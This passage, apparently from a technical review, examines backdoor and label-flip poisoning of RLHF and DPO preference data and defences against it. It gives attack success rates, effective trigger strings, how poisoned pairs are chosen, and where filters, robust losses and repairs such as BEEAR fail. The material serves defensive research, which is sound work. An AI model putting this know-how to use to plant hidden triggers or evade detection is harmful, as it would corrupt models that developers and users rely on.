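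The researchers had a clean reward model choose among answers from the poisoned language models. After the initial fine-tuning and the first round of best-of-N, it seldom chose an answer containing the name, even when the poisoned reward model preferred one. It chose such answers regularly only once most of the candidates contained the name.

The researchers simulated the defence by re-ranking answers. They didn't retrain the language model on the clean reward model's selections, so they didn't test the defence over a full training run. In the later rounds, the clean model selected from answers that a poisoned reward model had already helped to produce. With separate sources, those rounds would have started from a less damaged language model. The results after the initial fine-tuning are therefore more relevant, as well as more encouraging, than those from the later rounds.

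On SHP, however, the clean reward model favoured poisoned answers over the original preferred answers in 64.7% of direct comparisons, compared with only 22.2% on HH-RLHF. If the clean model also slightly favours the language model's own answers that mention the name, repeated rounds could slowly increase the mentions without any poison in the reward data. Only retraining would show whether this happens.

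#### When only the reward model is poisoned

Separate sources might also help when the attacker poisons only the reward data, because a reward model can't select an answer the language model never writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model mentioned the name in the intended way in more than 5.3% of answers. They suggest that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a name the clean language model already uses that often.

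But their results don't support 5.3% as a minimum, because six of the 18 successful attacks started below it. Negative mentions of Planned Parenthood on HH-RLHF rose from 2.4% after fine-tuning to 75.2% after three rounds, and more rounds might make weaker attacks succeed. A name that the model almost never mentions would be safer, but how rare it must be depends on the number of candidates and rounds.

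Separation gives much less protection when the attacker wants something the language model already does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and took the reward data from a different source, so their experiment already had the proposed separation. RankPoison still made the answers longer, because any language model produces some longer answers for the reward model to favour.

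DPO has no separate reward model. A developer using it can take the initial fine-tuning data from elsewhere, but poisoned preference pairs still affect the final model.

A developer with two independent sources of preference data could also look for poisoning by training a reward model on each and finding outputs on which the two models strongly disagree. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models preferred a poisoned answer to the original preferred answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the clean model. A name that appeared in many of the outputs on which the developer's models disagreed would be worth investigating, although the models would also disagree for reasons other than poisoning, such as differences between the annotators.

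### How much poison a filter must catch

A loss filter, which removes pairs with a high loss, faces a different problem in each of the three studies. RankPoison flips close comparisons, so the false labels have an ordinary loss. The DPO attack flips very clear comparisons, but the model can learn to fit them using the trigger, which lowers their loss. In the third study, many of the injected pairs have labels that a clean model would also predict. Loss filtering is therefore a poor general defence, even against an attacker who has not studied it.

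The studies rule out other kinds of detector less firmly, because none measured both how much poison a detector caught and how the retrained model behaved.

| Study | Detectors tested | Poison caught | Effect after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | High-loss removal | Not reported | Longer answers to 65% of prompts, down from 73% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Spectral, gradient, high-loss and low-loss | At best 60%, for one attack | Not reported |
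| Baumgärtner and colleagues | None | – | Not tested |

Both measurements matter because the share of poison a filter must remove depends on the attack. If 5% of the data is poisoned, a filter would have to remove about 80% of the RankPoison flips to bring them down to 1%, the rate at which that attack failed. For the DPO backdoor on Llama 2, removing 90% would still leave about 0.5% of the data poisoned, which was enough for the attack to partly succeed.

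## Training objectives designed to tolerate bad labels

A developer who can't find the false labels can leave them in the data and change the training loss to reduce the harm they do. ALIBI does this by adding noise to the labels. Researchers have also proposed replacements for the DPO loss, but designed the ones described here to handle honest labelling mistakes or over-fitting, not attacks.

The DPO loss on a pair is $L(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the difference between the two $\beta$-weighted terms in the DPO formula. This margin corresponds to the gap between two reward scores. A label pushes on it with strength $1-\sigma(m)$, which is the size of the slope in the wine-stain example.

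### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair contains. An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, adds a little of the loss for the opposite label, which makes the model less confident about everything. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts it instead:

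$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $L(m)$ is the loss on the given label and $L(-m)$ the loss on the reversed one.

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. If $L_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the loss on the correct label, the terms for the wrong label drop out and the expected rDPO loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_{\mathrm{true}} = L_{\mathrm{true}}.$$

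The correction adds the same amount, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to the push of every label. With 40% of labels flipped, that amount is 2, so in the wine-stain example rDPO raises the correct label's push from 0.18 to 2.18 and the flipped label's from 0.82 to 2.82. Since 60% of labels are correct, the average push is $0.6 \times 2.18 - 0.4 \times 2.82 = 0.18$ in the right direction, the same as with clean data. But each flipped label pushes harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The method depends on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones on similar comparisons.

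rDPO worked very well on random label flips, the errors it was designed for. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, after randomly flipping each label with a probability of 40%. A separate sentiment model gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO on clean data. The correction also helped when they applied it to a reward model and then trained with PPO, raising the average from 0.78 to 0.94. They had removed pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores beforehand, so this dataset had much clearer right answers than ordinary preference data.

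They also prove that rDPO's error shrinks as the dataset grows. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data to reach the same error, which is 25 times as many when the flip rate is 40%. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and enough variety in the answers. The performance guarantee also assumes a log-linear language model, whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features.

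### What the correction does to a targeted attack

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, an attacker needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels. If a developer knew this rate and set $\varepsilon = 0.003$, rDPO would multiply the loss on the given label by about 1.003 and subtract about 0.003 times the loss on the reversed one. This would add about 0.003 to each label's weight in the gradient, so training would be almost identical to ordinary DPO and the developer would gain practically nothing.

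Setting $\varepsilon$ higher doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a harmful answer appears in 20 pairs against equally good opponents, and a share $p$ of its labels say that it wins. The best-fitting probability that it wins is $p$ under DPO, $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO and $p(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$ under conservative DPO. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an answer that should always lose, this gives:

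| Labels flipped out of 20 | DPO | rDPO | Conservative DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 19% | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 75% | 81% | 70% |
| 18 | 90% | 100% | 82% |

rDPO exaggerates whatever the majority of labels says. This is useful against scattered mistakes, but it strengthens the attack once most of the labels on an answer are false. Conservative DPO weakens the false preference slightly, and weakens honest preferences just as much.

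In practice, a developer doesn't know the flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data. On real preference data, the chosen value would probably reflect ordinary disagreement between annotators far more than a small attack.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO is weak against flipped labels and proposes another modification, Dr. DPO, which adds a second parameter, $\beta'$, to change how much each pair counts in training. A default value of 1.0 performed well, but the best value may depend on the data and the task. A developer who tuned $\beta'$ using average accuracy would face the same difficulty, because a targeted attack hardly changes that average.

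### Aiming for a fixed margin

DPO always gives a lower loss for a wider margin, so long training can turn a slight preference into an extreme one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this by setting a target. If $h$ is the margin before multiplying by $\beta$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. At that margin, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's is $e^5$, or about 148, times the ratio under the reference model. If the margin goes past 5, the loss rises again and training pulls the margin back.

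When all 20 labels are consistently false, DPO keeps widening the wrong margin for as long as training continues, while IPO stops at the target. IPO limits how strong the false preference becomes but doesn't identify which labels are false, so the harmful answer still wins. If only some of the 20 labels are false, the best-fitting IPO margin is the average of +5 for each false label and −5 for each correct one, so it changes sign when half the labels are false, as with the other methods.

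The same averaging weakens honest preferences when many labels are wrong. With 40% random flips, the best margin is only a fifth of the target. This may explain why IPO reached 0.82, lower than ordinary DPO, in Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test.

### The objectives under a backdoor attack

Fu and colleagues compared several objectives in PoisonBench (ICML 2025), a benchmark that covers 22 language models and two types of attack. The first, content injection, is the backdoor that promotes a name such as Tesla. The second, alignment deterioration, uses a trigger to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.

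For alignment deterioration, the attacker adds the trigger and flips the label. The researchers poisoned 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers in four respects. They chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in the targeted respect but little overall. When they targeted helpfulness, the answers favoured by the false labels averaged 2.43 for helpfulness, while the other answers in those pairs averaged 4.34. The overall scores were almost equal, at 14.15 and 14.35 respectively.

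Fu and colleagues compared training objectives by attacking Llama-2-7b on HH-RLHF, targeting helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They measured attack success as the number of points by which answers to triggered prompts scored below a clean model's answers, according to a separate reward model. The stealth score is 100 minus the change in score on prompts without the trigger.

| Objective | Success: helpfulness | Success: harmlessness | Average success | Average stealth score |
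|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 93.50 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 95.09 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 95.36 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 95.66 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 88.39 |

SLiC-HF stops rewarding a wider margin between preferred and rejected answers once the margin reaches a set size, and it also trains directly on the preferred answers. SimPO uses no reference model and adjusts for answer length.

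Only IPO made a sizeable improvement, reducing average attack success by about a quarter compared with DPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because IPO overfits less. They also describe rDPO as more vulnerable, but its average attack success is slightly lower than DPO's, and only its helpfulness figure is higher, by about half a point. They don't state the flip rate they used for rDPO or how much results varied between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

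IPO's stealth score suggests that the improvement is smaller than it looks. On prompts without the trigger, the IPO model's helpfulness differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. The stealth score doesn't show whether helpfulness rose or fell. If it fell, only about 8 of the 29.5 points of damage depended on the trigger, and the rest affected ordinary users too. A developer would notice this wider damage more easily than a hidden backdoor.

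### How much the results depend on the model and the trigger

The choice of model affects attack success far more than the choice of objective. In the content-injection tests, with 3% of HH-RLHF poisoned, average attack success across four names ranged from 0.67% for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.90% for Qwen-1.5-14b. In their text, Fu and colleagues give the highest figure as 81.34, which is the average multiplied by the stealth score. Yi-1.5-9b remained hard to attack even after five passes through the data instead of one.

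Larger models were not consistently safer. Average attack success in the Qwen-2.5 series was 8% for the smallest model, 78% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 series, the larger model was slightly more resistant. Llama-2-7b, the model used to compare the objectives, had an even wider gap between Trump (96%) and Tesla (4%) than Llama-3-8b.

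Alignment deterioration varied less between models, with averages from 13 to 33 points, but it depended on which quality was attacked. Attacks on helpfulness lowered alignment by 21 to 58 points, while attacks on honesty never lowered it by more than 12.

The low attack success for Tesla depended heavily on the trigger. On Llama-3-8b, "What do you think?" gave an attack success of 5.6%, but "SUDO" gave 96.6% and "energy saving mode" gave 93.6%. Triggers that fit poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best. This may help defenders, since a strange phrase is easier to spot than a natural question.

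Searching for the exact trigger may not be enough. Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8b on poisoned prompts containing "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" and clean prompts containing 2022 or 2023. The model's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for the two poisoned years. The score was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year was a trigger in training. On the same model, rewording the trigger "What do you think?" as "What are your thoughts?" still caused about 40% of the original damage to helpfulness.

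Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla by about four. According to the fitted formula, a filter that reduced the poison from 3% to 1.5% would cut the mentions to about a ninth. A partial defence could therefore be worth having against a weak attack. The formula fails for strong attacks, since it predicts that Trump would appear in more than 100% of answers at 3% poison.

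### Filtering and removal in the same benchmark

Fu and colleagues also tested a severe filter, training only on the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs that scored highest on a measure of instruction-following. On Llama-3-8b, the effect of the attack on helpfulness fell from 48 points to 8, and the effect of the attack on instruction-following fell from 47 to 6. Results on Qwen-1.5-14b were similar.

These are among the largest improvements any filter has achieved against preference poisoning, but the cause isn't clear. A random tenth of the data would still be 5% poisoned, but it would contain about 310 poisoned pairs instead of 3,098, and training on it would take a tenth as many steps. Either change could weaken the backdoor even if the filter detected no poisoned pairs. Fu and colleagues don't report training on a random tenth. Screening the finished model's answers with Llama Guard, a safety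 classifier, barely affected the attacks, probably because unhelpful answers usually aren't unsafe.

They also removed backdoors from trained models in two ways. The first method trained the model to give normal answers to prompts containing the trigger, and the second treated the poisoned answers as rejected ones. On Llama-3-8b, mentions of Trump fell from 7,397 in 8,552 test answers to 18 with the first method and none with the second. A clean model mentioned him 36 times. The first method requires the developer to know the trigger and the second requires the poisoned data, so both can be used only after the attack has been found.

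A robust preference objective also can't protect the fine-tuning that comes before it. When the researchers poisoned that stage instead, average content-injection success on the small model Phi-2 rose from 3.6% to 86.4%.

### Guarantees when an attacker controls a small share of the pairs

rDPO's guarantee covers only random flips. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who can inspect all the data and change any share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, including the outputs as well as the labels.

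Their method fits the reward model to the pairs that agree with it best:

1. Start with a model that gives every output the same score.
2. Keep the share $1-\varepsilon$ of the pairs that the current model fits best.
3. Fit the model again to those pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit barely improves.

The method first rescales and filters the features, because the attacker may have altered them too. When the data cover some behaviours poorly, it also considers every reward model that fits nearly as well as the best one, and chooses behaviour that does well even under the least favourable of these models.

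The four steps amount to repeated loss outlier removal, which failed in Wu and colleagues' language-model experiment. The proof depends on how well the honest data cover the possible outputs, so it doesn't contradict that result. Mandal and colleagues prove three results, each with a different coverage condition.

| What the honest data must cover | How the loss in performance can grow with the corrupted share $\varepsilon$ |
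|---|---|
| Every direction in which outputs can differ | Almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$ |
| The directions that matter for the behaviour the developer wants | In proportion to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
| Those directions, with a further condition on the average features of the wanted behaviour | In proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |

All three also assume that the dataset is large enough, that the corrupted share has a known limit, and that rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features. The growth rates matter for small attacks because, with the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ bound, a sixteenfold reduction in poisoning only halves the possible loss.

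The first condition is very hard for a language model to meet. If the features have length at most 1, the average squared difference between the two outputs' features must be at least $5\varepsilon$ in every direction, which is 0.015 at 0.3% poisoning. A feature that identifies one answer appearing in 20 of 30,000 pairs reaches at most 0.0007, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The attacker can then control nearly all the evidence about that answer.

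The number of features creates a more general limit. The difference between two feature vectors of length at most 1 has a squared length of at most 4. This total is spread over $d$ directions, so the least-covered direction gets at most $4/d$, and the condition can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at most $0.8/d$. LLaMA-7B represents text with 4,096 numbers, so for a reward model that takes a weighted sum of them, the guarantee could cover a poisoning rate of at most 0.02%, or about five pairs in 30,000.

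The guarantees also concern average performance. A backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in ordinary prompts hardly lowers the average, however harmful the resulting answers are. In a revision dated July 2026, Mandal and colleagues describe preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language-model fine-tuning to future work.

### How many pairs an attacker needs

A developer might instead hope to show that any successful attack would need an unrealistic amount of poisoned data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many pairs an attacker must inject to steer a model to within a set distance of the attacker's chosen behaviour. It assumes linear rewards for RLHF, log-linear language models for DPO, and an attacker who knows the whole training set-up and can write a pair with any desired difference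 in features.

Most of their results are upper limits on the number of pairs the attacker needs, and these limits grow with the size of the original dataset. They show that a certain number of pairs is enough, but a smaller attack might also succeed, so the results offer a developer no protection. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites them as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the dataset, which an upper limit can't show.

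For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which could offer some. Ignoring rounding and the attacker's tolerance for error, the attacker must add at least

$$3.6\,\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\|^2 - n$$

pairs. Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the parameters of the attacker's target and the reference model, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $n$ is the number of original pairs. With $\lambda = 1$ and a distance of 10, the limit is about 360 minus $n$. For a dataset of 30,000 pairs it is negative, so it rules out nothing.

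Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. Their comparison uses the same lower limit, so it is informative only for small datasets or very distant targets. They argue that real attackers often have distant targets.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives corresponding limits for label flips. It studies log-linear DPO, where each flip changes the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector. To make training end at the target, the attacker needs flips whose vectors together cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the loss on the honest data at that target. Each vector has length at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips.

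A stronger limit takes account of how closely the vectors align. If none is longer than $B$, and $\mu$ is the greatest similarity between any two of them, from 0 to 1, then no attack with $K$ flips can reach the target exactly when

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose $B = 1$ and $\|g^\dagger\| = 10$. The attacker needs at least 100 flips if the vectors are all at right angles, 21 if $\mu = 0.2$, and 10 if $\mu = 1$. Flips on similar pairs reinforce one another, which fits the explanation that repeated answers made Wu and colleagues' language model easy to attack.

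Because $\mu$ is the similarity of the two most similar vectors in the whole dataset, a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons brings it close to 1 and leaves only the weakest limit. The paper offers an alternative condition based on the combined effect of all the vectors, but both conditions rule out only one exact target at a time. An attacker who wants a particular answer to win would accept many different final models, so a developer would have to rule out all of them.

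The paper's experiments test whether its algorithms can find a set of label flips known to exist. On 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, the researchers chose seven flips, calculated the target those flips would produce, and gave the algorithms only the target. Both algorithms recovered all seven. After retraining, the attacked model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the one trained with the original seven flips. The target was reachable by design, so the test doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need to reach a harmful target chosen in advance.

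## Finding and removing backdoors after preference training

A developer who misses poisoned data can still try to repair the trained model. One approach is to recover the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Another is to train against the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Both have worked on models that learned a backdoor from preference data, but those models were trained on far more poisoned data than an attacker would need.

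### How much poison survives RLHF

Early evidence suggested that a backdoor would rarely reach the finished model. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The accuracy columns below show how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Pairs poisoned | Accuracy with the trigger, 7B | Accuracy with the trigger, 13B | Backdoor in the chat model after one pass of PPO |
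|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% | No |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% | No |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | No |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% | No |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | Yes |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | Yes |

With 5% of the data poisoned, the 7B reward model preferred the harmful answer about 72% of the time, almost as often as a clean model prefers the safe one. But it was nearly as corrupted at 4%, when the chat model stayed safe. So the reward model's accuracy can't explain why the backdoor appeared in the chat model at 5%.

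The more likely explanation is that the language model writes its own answers during PPO, so the reward model's false preference matters only when the language model writes a harmful answer to a prompt that contains the trigger. More poison puts the trigger in more prompts. It also strengthens the false preference, so each of these harmful answers earns a larger reward.

The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, a second pass of PPO was enough to produce the backdoor, although it was weaker than with one pass at 5%. Poisoning only prompts about murder also produced a backdoor at 3%, but it had a limited effect on other topics.

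Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO. Using new, trusted prompts for PPO would keep the trigger out of that stage. If the explanation above is right, this should weaken the attack considerably without requiring any detection.

They thought poisoning 5% of the data would probably be impractical for a real attacker. This is less reassuring for DPO, because Pathmanathan and colleagues had partial success on Llama 2 7B by poisoning only 0.5% of the pairs.

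### A competition to recover the triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find triggers in models poisoned this way. The organisers trained five Llama 2 7B models with RLHF, each with a different trigger. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to the end of any prompt, made the answers as harmful as possible.

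A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-string score to the real-trigger score. The next two covered 84% and 65% of that distance, and five of the 12 covered less than a quarter.

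The second-placed entry contained one of the triggers, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. It also contained another that was correct except for a missing exclamation mark.

#### How the best teams searched

A language model stores an embedding for each token in its vocabulary. The two best teams reasoned that training would move the embeddings of a trigger's tokens unusually far, because the trigger appears so often in the poisoned data. All five models came from the same base model, so the teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and the other four.

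For four of the models, this reduced the winning team's list from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62, so the number of possible five-token strings fell from about $3 \times 10^{22}$ to less than a billion. The team then randomly replaced one token at a time and kept each change that made the answers more harmful.

A string that produces harmful answers is not necessarily the trigger. On one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. If a developer trained the model to ignore that string, the real trigger might still work. Models without a backdoor can also have strings that bypass their safety training, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data.

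#### Help that a real defender would lack

The teams had several advantages:

- five models from the same base, each with a different trigger
- a clean reward model to measure how harmful each answer was
- the knowledge that every model had a trigger, and where in the prompt it worked
- hints that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English
- a poisoning rate of 25%, five times what the 2023 attack needed

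The hints made a real difference. On one model, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and the second-place team guessed "Global" and "ing" to complete the phrase.

The related models would be the hardest advantage to replace. A developer could compare the finished model with a copy from before preference training, but ordinary training also changes embeddings. Comparing five similarly trained models made these changes easier to discount. Rando and colleagues call for methods that don't need related models and for tests at lower poisoning rates.

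If the developer can recover the trigger, the rest of the repair is fairly easy. In PoisonBench, training on normal answers to prompts containing the trigger almost eliminated the backdoor that made the model mention Trump.

### Training against an imitation of the trigger

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They compared the internal representations of prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models, including one poisoned through RLHF. In each model, adding the trigger moved the representations in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt was about.

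This is consistent with the failure of spectral outlier removal on DPO data, because comparing the same prompt with and without the trigger removes the variation between topics that otherwise hides the trigger's effect. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison, but can search for a shift in the representations that has the same result.

The defender needs three sets of examples. In the tests on chat models, the first set was 400 harmful requests with the safe answers that the model gave when the trigger was absent. The second paired the same requests with the single word "Sure", to stand for the start of a harmful answer. The third was 300 ordinary conversations. The repair then works as follows:

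1. Start with a shift $\delta$ of zero at one layer of the model, applied to the last five tokens of the prompt.
2. Adjust $\delta$ so that the model becomes more likely to begin with "Sure" and less likely to give the safe answer. The same $\delta$ must work for all the harmful requests.
3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and train the model to give the safe answers despite it, while also training on the ordinary conversations.
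4. Repeat from step 1 until the model's score on a general test of helpfulness stops changing.

In step 2, the defender solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{harm}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big],$$

where $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output for request $x_i$ with the shift added, and $L$ is the usual loss for predicting text. Step 3 then minimises

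$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

over the model's parameters $\theta$, where the second sum covers the ordinary conversations. The defender never learns which words make up the trigger. If $\delta^*$ has nearly the same effect inside the model as the trigger, resisting one should also mean resisting the other.

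#### Results on preference-trained models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on two of the five competition models. They measured attack success as the share of 120 new harmful requests, with the trigger added, for which GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating. MT-Bench uses a language model to score answers to general questions out of 10.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
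|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First competition model | 95.0% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| Fifth competition model | 91.7% | 0.8% | 3.92 | 4.17 |

The 0.8% is one request in 120. A stricter check counted answers without the usual words of refusal, and there were three in 120 on the fifth model. By either measure, attack success fell by more than 90 percentage points on both models, although the defender didn't know the trigger.

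The repair caused no measurable loss of helpfulness, but MT-Bench scores improved partly because the models were poor to begin with. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have damaged the models, and step 3 includes some ordinary training that could undo part of that damage. The repair might reduce helpfulness more in a model that started out better. MT-Bench was their only measure of helpfulness, and they acknowledge that it mostly measures style and can fail to detect changes in reasoning. It also isn't designed to test whether a repaired model has started to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

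Both models were trained on data that was 25% poisoned. A weaker backdoor might be easier to remove because the model depends on it less, or harder to find because the shift it causes is smaller.

#### Results on fine-tuned models

The other six models in the *BEEAR* tests learned their backdoors from fine-tuning examples, with no preference labels. On five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, attack success rates fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. MT-Bench scores rose by up to 0.61.

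The sixth was a version of Mistral 7B that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. The number of programming tasks with insecure answers fell from 8 of 17 to none. In this test, the defender had 1,000 examples of insecure code from the same source as the attacker's data, which a real developer would be unlikely to have.

Zeng and colleagues also used two of the fine-tuned models to compare BEEAR with a search for actual trigger words. When the defender knew the trigger's length and position, the word search reduced attack success to 3.3%, slightly below BEEAR's 4.2%. When the defender searched at the end of the prompt but the trigger was at the beginning, attack success was still 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The word search also took more than 20 hours on eight graphics processors, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

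#### What the defender must guess

The defender doesn't need to guess the trigger itself, but does need to guess what the trigger makes the model do. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may be less effective if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against harmful answers in general. The same problem would arise with the injected pairs that made models praise Coca Cola, because a shift that makes the model answer "Sure" to dangerous requests has no obvious connection with mentioning the drink.

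They also did not test an attacker who had planned for BEEAR. They suggest such an attacker might look for a backdoor that moves the representations in several different directions, because a single shift could not imitate it.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation, although it wasn't designed around BEEAR. It used angry remarks of many kinds as the trigger, so no single string activated the backdoor. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data and used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters.

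They then tried six defences. Three of them delete suspicious data before retraining:

- **ONION** looks for text that a language model finds oddly improbable.
- **Spectral outlier removal** used features from a general text embedding, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.
- **Activation clustering** sorts the model's internal representations into two groups and deletes the smaller one.

BEEAR and WAG change the finished model. WAG averages the model's parameters with those of a similar model trained on clean data. CleanGen does not change the model, but compares its word choices with a clean model's as it generates text and replaces those that look suspicious.

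The first two results columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to violent requests that included an angry remark. The last column covers prompts that should not have triggered the backdoor.

| Defence | Remarks used in training | New remarks | Harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.5% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| ONION | 69.7% | 70.5% | 21.0% |
| Spectral outlier removal | 74.1% | 72.5% | 22.7% |
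| Activation clustering | 76.4% | 75.2% | 26.3% |
| BEEAR | 74.9% | 72.7% | 24.6% |
| WAG | 53.7% | 53.2% | 18.2% |
| CleanGen | 73.3% | 72.3% | 21.7% |

BEEAR lowered attack success by less than five percentage points here, but by more than 90 on the competition models. It also slightly increased harmful answers elsewhere. The obvious explanation is that differently worded remarks don't all cause the same shift, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

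One is that the model was not reliably safe even without the trigger. The 20.7% in the last column is about 41 harmful answers to 200 prompts, only 50 of which were violent requests. BEEAR takes its examples of safe behaviour from the model's own answers to harmful requests. If the model often complied with those requests without the trigger, some of the examples would have taught it to comply.

BEEAR's settings may also have contributed to the failure. Dutta and colleagues used those from the original paper, which applied the shift at the ninth of 32 layers. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so the ninth may not be the best place to apply it. Testing BEEAR on the same model with a fixed trigger would show how much of the failure comes from the trigger's varied wording, but the defence tests cover only the varied trigger.

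#### How much weight averaging helped

Dutta and colleagues' description of WAG as only marginally effective seems too harsh, because even a successful repair wouldn't bring these figures down to zero. When they used "SUDO" as the trigger instead, the same model still gave harmful answers to 41.5% of violent requests that included new angry remarks, and to 34% at a 1% poisoning rate. The remarks were not the trigger for those models, so these rates roughly indicate how the model would behave after a complete repair.

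Relative to that baseline, WAG removed between half and two thirds of the attack's effect on new remarks, while BEEAR removed less than a tenth.

WAG's result depends on giving the clean model equal weight in the average. Attack success on the training remarks was 67.2% when the poisoned model had 70% of the weight and 72.8% when it had 80%. The clean model was fine-tuned on the unpoisoned version of the same dataset, so a developer with that data could train on it and discard the poisoned model. Averaging makes more sense when the poisoned model has useful abilities that the clean one lacks.

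Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It caught more of them, with fewer false alarms, when its instructions described the type of trigger and how it fitted into the prompt. A defender who didn't already suspect angry remarks would not know to write those instructions.

### Continuing to train on clean data

The simplest repair is to keep training the poisoned model in the usual way on examples and preference pairs from a trusted source, stopping when its general performance stops improving. The developer does not need a hypothesis about the trigger or what it does.

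However, the clean data have little direct effect on the backdoor, because DPO changes the model's behaviour on the prompts it is trained on and none of the clean prompts contains the trigger. The model can become safer on every clean prompt and still behave the same way when the trigger appears. Clean training removes the backdoor only if it also changes the internal computations the backdoor relies on.

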